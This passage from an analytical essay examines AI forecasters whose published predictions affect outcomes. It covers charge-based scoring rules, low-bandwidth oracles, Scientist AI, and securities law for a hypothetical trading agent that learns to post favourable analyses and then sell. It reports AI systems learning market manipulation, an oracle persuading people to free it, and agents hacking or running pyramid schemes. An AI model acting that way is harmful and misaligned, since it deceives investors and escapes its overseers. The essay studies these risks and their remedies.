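The first term is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency. Chance makes this squared gap positive on average even for a perfect forecast, so the second term subtracts the part due to chance.

Two events are enough. Suppose a forecaster publishes 60% for each of two similar, unrelated companies, and each then has a 60% chance of a fall:

| Result | Chance | Charge |
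|---|---|---|
| Both fall | 36% | 0.16 |
| One falls | 48% | −0.24 |
| Neither falls | 16% | 0.36 |

The average charge for the honest forecast is zero. If the forecaster publishes 100% for both, each has an 80% chance of a fall and the average charge is 0.04. The honest forecast therefore has the lower average charge, even though the 100% forecast gets a better ordinary Brier score. The charge works without a list of actions, provided that a correct forecast exists.

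Oesterheld and colleagues arrive at the same quantity by measuring regret, which compares the forecaster's score with that of a rival who knows the probabilities that the forecaster's reports produced. If publishing 100% leads to a probability of 80%, the forecaster scores −0.20 on average and the rival, who says 80%, scores −0.16, so the regret is 0.04. They proved that, under mild conditions, a forecaster's average regret shrinks to zero if and only if its average error does.

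The charge doesn't work for a single election or takeover, because there is only one outcome. The events that share a forecast must also be alike. Suppose that, leaving influence aside, one company has a 90% chance of a fall and another has a 30% chance. A forecaster who publishes 60% for both would face an average charge of −0.09, which is better for the forecaster than the zero charge for two honest, separate forecasts. The principal therefore has to decide which events to group before the forecaster reports.

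Every correct forecast has an expected charge of zero, so the forecaster in the bank example has no reason to prefer 10%, 60% or 90%. The score therefore no longer favours making the outcome predictable, but even a tiny short position in the bank would give the forecaster a reason to prefer one forecast over the others. Boeken and colleagues tested the estimate on simulated data with samples of 2 to 46 outcomes and confirmed that it was right on average. They compared fixed forecasts and did not train a model on the charge.

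### Short horizons and small audiences

Another approach is to keep the score unchanged and ask questions that readers have little chance to affect. Boeken and colleagues mention a 2021 study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland, which used horizons so short that new public-health measures would hardly change the result. This is possible in an epidemic because a new restriction takes time to reduce infections, but share prices can respond within hours. Andrew Left had sold his Nvidia position at a profit less than two hours after his tweet, so a one-week horizon would give readers ample time to react.

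Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits what the system can say. It picks an answer from a short list that people have checked in advance, and its reward depends only on that answer, so it gains nothing from a plan spread over many questions. The design is meant to stop a very capable system from persuading people to let it escape their control, and does less to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose the possible answers are shares, and the oracle must pick the one that will rise most next week. Without an announcement, share A would rise 5% and share B 3%. If being named adds 1 percentage point, A is the only correct answer. If it adds 4 points, the oracle can make either answer correct by choosing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

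They also warn against splitting a long answer between two oracles. If each supplies half of a ten-bit message, each half may be harmless even when the whole message is harmful. The principal should check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

A smaller audience weakens the incentive under any score. In the share example, if only a tenth of the usual readers see the forecast and its influence falls in proportion, that influence drops from 0.5 to 0.05. The largest possible distortion under the Brier score drops from 25 points to 2.5. But the forecast is useful to fewer people, and the protection ends if someone leaks the forecast.

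### Predictors without goals

All these designs assume a forecaster that aims for a high score, or at least learns to behave as if it did. Some researchers would prefer to build a predictor that has no aims. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) suggests treating a language model as a predictor of text and describing circumstances in which the predicted text would be useful. For example, a user might ask for the report that a careful economist would write next year. The paper warns that the model may predict that another AI system would write the report, and reproduce any manipulation that system would put in it.

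The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are developing a more elaborate proposal called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as a system that generates theories to explain data and uses them to estimate the probabilities of answers. The system was to have no lasting goals and no awareness of its own situation. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) let the predictor forecast the effects of its own published answers but, as a safeguard, give it no stake in those effects.

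They would do this in two ways. First, the training data would record most text as somebody's claim, so the predictor would learn from "the analyst wrote that the shares will fall" without learning to talk like the analyst. Second, the training would be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it would use a fixed set of data and that no reward, update or choice between versions could depend on what happened after a forecast was published. Developers could add those later events to the data for a new predictor, but only as ordinary observations.

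A separate program, the scaffold, would decide what to publish. In the bank example, the predictor would estimate the chance of a run for each forecast that the newspaper might print. The estimate would equal the printed forecast at 10%, 60% and 90%, and the scaffold would choose between these three by a written rule that people can inspect. If no forecast equaled its estimate, the scaffold could pick the one that came closest.

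A rule that picks 10% because it spares the bank is still steering, since it chooses a forecast for its effect. It is an improvement, though, because outsiders can read the rule and object to it. Whoever writes the rule has the same power as the owner who picks a learner's starting forecast, and a rule written for a short seller could pick 90%. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse of an honest predictor from the scope of their argument.

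Bengio and colleagues' main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, and the most that training could multiply that share. In a hypothetical case where one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training could raise this share a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small, because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards them.

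This argument is weaker for market forecasts than for the catastrophes the theorem covers. A single forecast that is five points too high can move a share price, even if it isn't coordinated with other errors. Protection against that kind of distortion has to come from the training, which gives the predictor no reason to prefer one error to another.

The 2026 paper makes a theoretical case for the design. It gives requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but not a finished algorithm. It also leaves open what happens when several such predictors interact, and acknowledges that a predictor might hold beliefs it cannot express in words. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends surrounding the predictor with partly independent checks. For instance, if an AI agent proposed to install a software patch, the predictor would estimate the risks, and explicit criteria would determine whether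 to proceed, ask a person or stop.

Competition could undo some of this protection. A developer can refuse to choose between versions by how accurate their published forecasts turn out to be. But if readers keep subscribing to the firm with the best record, the market will still favour any predictor whose errors happen to make events more predictable, even if nobody trained it to do so.

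## Rules for an AI publisher with a stake

Developers can train a forecaster so that it gains nothing from its readers' reactions, but a firm that wants trading profits has little reason to do so. The firm's readers then depend on securities law, which assumes that a person decides what to publish and when to trade.

Suppose a small company connects a language model to a brokerage account and to a social media account with 200,000 followers. An investor supplies the money and a separate developer supplies the model. The company tells the agent only to maximise returns and keeps training it on its results. After a few weeks, the agent routinely buys shares, posts about them and then sells, though nobody told it to post before selling. For example, it buys 50,000 shares in a little-known firm at $20, posts an accurate, favourable analysis that ends "We own this and see $30", and sells at $23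 within the hour, making $150,000.

### Who intended to mislead

A human author who, before posting, had arranged to sell at $23 could be prosecuted, because her post would be a half-truth about her own trading. The agent's post misleads readers just as much, but Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, a guilty state of mind. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) points out that when an autonomous agent makes the decisions, it is unclear who, if anyone, has that state of mind. In December 2024 the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, reminded firms that existing law covers their use of AI, but did not explain how rules that require intent apply to autonomous systems.

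A court cannot convict a program, and it normally determines a company's state of mind from that of its employees. In the first week, the operator's staff might have known nothing about the agent's routine. By the fourth week, the trading log would show perhaps twenty favourable posts, each followed by a sale within the hour. If the staff read the log and let the agent carry on, a court could find them at least reckless, which is enough for an SEC lawsuit in most courts. If they never read it, the SEC would have to argue that the danger was too obvious to ignore.

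Published experiments support that argument. Byrd's simulated trader learned to manipulate the tone of its own posts for profit. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes an algorithm that learned to manipulate prices without posting anything. It traded in a simulated market and held a contract whose value depended on the average price there. If such a contract let it sell a million shares at the day's average price, and heavy buying raised that average by 10 cents, it would gain $100,000 on the contract and still profit after losing $40,000 on the purchases. The algorithm's only goal was profit, and two different training methods produced the same kind of strategy. The other traders gained overall from its losing trades, so they had no reason to report it. The losers were outsiders whose contracts depended on the average.

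The investor and the developer are further from the decision. An investor who sees only a monthly statement has probably not committed fraud. The SEC can sometimes recover profits from an innocent person who received them, but only if somebody else broke the law. A developer that supplies a general-purpose model to thousands of customers knows even less about this customer. Its legal position would be worse if it had advertised the agent's trading record, or had learned of the routine and done nothing.

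Hall (2026) writes in *Agentic AI and securities law* that the legal regime depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why". In the hypothetical, the company decided to deploy the agent, and the agent's training determined the rest. After OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction in 2026, Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* whether anything could substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime.

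### American proposals that do not depend on intent

One substitute for scienter is a duty to take care. The FAIRR Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023, would have made anyone who deploys an AI system liable for its securities violations unless they had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent them. Rauterberg describes this as replacing scienter with a negligence standard. Congress did not pass the bill before its session ended in January 2025. Under such a law, the operator would have to show, for example, that it had tested the agent with and without its posting tool and had checked whether sales clustered after posts. But nobody yet knows which tests are good enough, and a careful operator might still miss a subtle routine.

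The SEC proposed a different approach in July 2023. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the rules aimed to stop brokers and investment advisers from using AI and similar technology to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investors, which is close to a ban on steering. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. Its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that any future action would start with a new proposal. Even if adopted, the rules would have applied to the company in the hypothetical only if it was a broker or investment adviser.

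Regulators have since relied on existing duties. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, a May 2026 speech, the SEC's chairman rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regime and said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". The principle is sensible, but a speech cannot remove the scienter requirement from a fraud case. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, warns in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that AI agents may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision assumes.

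Brokers also disclaim responsibility for agents that customers connect to their accounts. In a June 2026 letter to the SEC, Foster, Sherman and five other House Democrats wrote that platforms were telling customers they did not control, supervise or audit these agents (Foster and Sherman 2026). The lawmakers asked what liability developers bear and urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal.

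### Whether an automated publisher is an adviser

The operator's legal position depends heavily on whether it counts as an investment adviser. Good faith does not excuse an adviser's failure to disclose, so the SEC would not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. Adviser status therefore matters even more for an AI publisher than for a human one, because a human's messages and orders may show what she intended.

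Like the newsletters in *Lowe*, the agent's public posts give everyone the same advice, but they are hardly disinterested, because the agent trades on every post. There is also a risk that many automated publishers will become advisers without anyone noticing, by giving individual advice. A human newsletter writer rarely has time to answer thousands of followers' questions about their own savings, but a chatbot can do it at almost no cost.

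Somebody still has to register, and Hall notes that the legal categories assume that people in firms do the regulated work under human supervision. Rauterberg discusses extending adviser status to financial influencers and requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest. The same change could cover an AI agent's operator, since the operator already runs the account and receives the fees.

### The European rules

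EU law puts less weight on intent. The Market Abuse Regulation (European Union, 2024) lists a form of manipulation that closely resembles the hypothetical. A person takes a position in a security, voices an opinion about it in the media, and profits from the opinion's effect on the price, without having disclosed the conflict of interest "in a proper and effective way" when voicing the opinion. The opinion need not be false, and the text does not mention a plan to deceive, although "taking advantage" of access to the media may imply some purpose. A separate EU directive requires member states to make manipulation a crime only in serious, intentional cases.

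American and EU law differ most in how they treat silence. If the agent praised the share and never mentioned its holding, an American court might see a pure omission, which Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements does not cover. In the EU, failing to disclose the holding makes the conduct manipulation. The agent in the hypothetical disclosed its holding by writing "We own this" but did not mention the exit, and whether that is "proper and effective" disclosure is open to argument.

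*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/958* (2016) requires people who produce investment recommendations to disclose every circumstance that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An order to sell within the hour is surely such a circumstance. Professional recommenders and people who present themselves as experts must also explain the time horizon of a recommendation and say whether they hold a net long or short position above 0.5% of the company's share capital. For a company worth €1 billion, that threshold is €5 million. A publisher with a €1 million position would therefore not have to disclose it under this rule, but the general rule on objectivity would still apply.

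Some of these duties assume human authors. Each recommendation must give the name and job title of every natural person involved in producing it. For the agent's posts, the list might contain only the employee who switched it on, or nobody. The Market Abuse Regulation also extends a company's liability to individuals who "participate in the decision", but no individual decided to publish or to sell here. The company itself is easier to hold responsible. A person who spreads misleading information is liable if they "ought to have known" that it was misleading, and a company that ignored its own trading log would struggle to show that it had no reason to know.

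European regulators have applied these principles to social media and, separately, to AI. ESMA (2026), the EU's securities regulator, told financial influencers that they need to know the market abuse rules when they post recommendations. Consob, the Italian regulator, said in *Finfluencers, ESMA issues tips for responsible conduct* (2026) that a disclaimer such as "This is not investment advice" is not enough to protect them. For firms that provide investment services, ESMA's 2024 guidance made management responsible for decisions, whether made by people or AI tools (FX News Group, *ESMA issues guidance to firms using AI in investment services*).

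None of these rules helps if the authorities cannot find the company. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, imagine an agent told only to grow its cryptocurrency holdings that launches a pyramid scheme. If the agent operates under a pseudonym and runs on a decentralised network, victims may have nobody to sue and no way to switch the agent off. Regulators still have some power over the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, but an agent can look for exchanges with weak identity checks.

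### Disclosing the exit as well as the position

A disclosed short position lends an author credibility, but the disclosure goes out of date when she closes the position. Coffee and Mitts (2020, *Petition for Rulemaking on Short and Distort*) therefore asked the SEC to require authors who had voluntarily disclosed a short position to announce when they had closed or hedged it, within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading, whichever was later. They also asked the SEC to confirm by rule that closing a position quickly can be scalping unless the author specifically disclosed the plan to do so. A general warning that the author might trade would not count. Authors who closed at or below their published valuation would be protected. An author who valued a share at $20 and bought it back at $42 would not be, but she could have qualified by publishing a valuation of $42, which would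 have caused fewer readers to panic.

The SEC responded in 2022 with a proposal on reporting large short positions, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The SEC Acts on Short-and-Distort Petition* (2022). Such reporting may alert regulators to suspicious trading, but readers would not learn from it when a particular author plans to close a position.

Short sellers changed the wording of their disclosures after prosecutors indicted Andrew Left. Institutional Investor reports that Muddy Waters, which had already told readers that it intended to start covering "a substantial majority" of its short positions on publication, added "possibly all". Kerrisdale Capital, also a short seller, sarcastically told readers to assume that it would buy "lots and lots of the stock" immediately after publishing. These statements are much more useful than a warning that the author may trade. But if every firm adopts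 them as a precaution, they will no longer help readers identify the few authors who plan to keep their positions.

An AI publisher could do better than the petition or the disclaimers. A 24-hour deadline is too slow for an agent that sells within the hour, but a program can post a notice in the same second it sells. It can also attach its standing orders to the analysis. Disclosure is harder for an agent that has no plan when it posts and chooses a new action every 30 seconds, but its operator can still publish what it usually does: "After its last 200 posts, this agent sold within an hour 93% of the time." Readers would learn more from that figure than from any statement of intent, and a regulator could check it against the brokerage records.

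### Whether disclosure protects readers

Disclosure helps only if readers discount the advice enough, and one experiment suggests that they may not. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a better look sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The second group suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice more heavily after disclosure, but not enough to offset the increase. Their average estimate was about $18, compared with about $17 without disclosure, and they earned less.

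Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect readers to discount what they say, or because they feel free to mislead people who have had fair warning. They found the effect again in experiments published in 2011. Other researchers' results are more mixed. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing Conflicts of Interest*, found that the harm from disclosure faded when participants gained experience and advisers had reputations to protect. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure worked better when investors could punish advisers. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*, concluded that disclosure had neither effect.

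Disclosure can therefore backfire, and it seems most likely to fail when advisers have nothing to lose. That is true of an anonymous account that can start again under another name, but not of an established forecasting firm.

The first of the two explanations could apply to an AI agent without any psychology. Suppose an agent claims that a $20 share is worth $30, and readers believe it. If they then see the agent's disclosure and believe only half of any gain it predicts, the same claim persuades them that the share is worth $25. An agent whose training rewards profit will tend to learn to claim $40, which brings their estimate back to $30. Byrd's simulation could test this by giving the reader program a disclosure and letting it learn how much to discount the agent's claims.

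### A minimum holding period

Requiring the publisher to hold its position for a time would make it bear some of the cost of being wrong. Coffee and Mitts did not ask for such a rule, although Mitts had argued elsewhere that a duty to hold until the market reaches a consensus could be justified.

The length of the period is the main problem. In Appel and Fos's study, targets of campaigns that proved right had not fallen much further than the others after a month, so a one-month rule would do little to punish careless research. A 200-day rule would do more, but a small investor who borrows $1 million of shares at 20% a year would pay about $160,000 in fees if the price did not move, compared with $16,000 for 20 days. These fees, and the risk of having to keep the position open while the price rises, would lead many honest authors to stop publishing.

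A rule that bars an AI agent from selling a share for 30 days after mentioning it is easy to enforce, because the broker can block the sales. The rule would also change what the agent learns, since a post that lifts the price for only an hour would earn it nothing. The agent could still profit from a post whose effect lasts for a month. It could also offset its position with options in another account, so the block would have to cover every account that the owner controls.

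### Separating publishing from trading

The remaining remedy is to separate those who write from those who trade. The European Commission's rules require investment firms that publish recommendations to describe the information barriers they have set up to prevent conflicts of interest. A barrier between people works because an analyst who does not know what the trading desk holds cannot slant a report to favor those holdings. Formal separation is not enough, since a fund like Hunterbrook's can still trade before its newsroom publishes.

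A single model with both a publishing tool and a trading account has no barrier between the two, because the computation that chooses the words has access to the positions. The operator can instead run two copies, one that writes and one that trades, and let neither see the other's work. This stops them from sharing information, but they may still share an incentive. If the operator trains both copies on the company's total profit, the writer can learn to steer readers in the trader's favor without ever seeing a trade. For example, if the trader usually buys shares that other people have been trading heavily, the writer will get higher rewards when it praises such shares, so it will learn to praise them.

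The operator must therefore also avoid using trading profit to train the writer or to choose between versions of it. Even then, two copies of one model will often draw the same conclusions from the same news, so the trading copy can work out what the writing copy is about to publish and buy first, a problem human firms rarely face. Using a different model for each job would make this harder. A ban on trading any share for a day before and after the writer mentions it would prevent most of the remaining abuse, but the operator would then have to warn the trading system about coming articles, and the warning is itself valuable information. A separate program that silently rejects forbidden orders could limit this leak.

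An auditor could test whether the separation works by giving the writer the same news many times while randomly changing what the trading account holds. If the posts are more favourable when the account owns the shares they discuss, information about its holdings is reaching the writer. The auditor would also need to compare the writer with a copy that had never been trained on profit, because the first test would miss a writer that had learned the trader's general habits.

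Separating publishing from trading would deprive human short sellers of the profits that pay for their research. This objection is weaker for an AI system that can produce a report for a few dollars, because its owner can live on subscriptions. An AI publisher that sends investigators to inspect factories would have a stronger case for trading on what they find.
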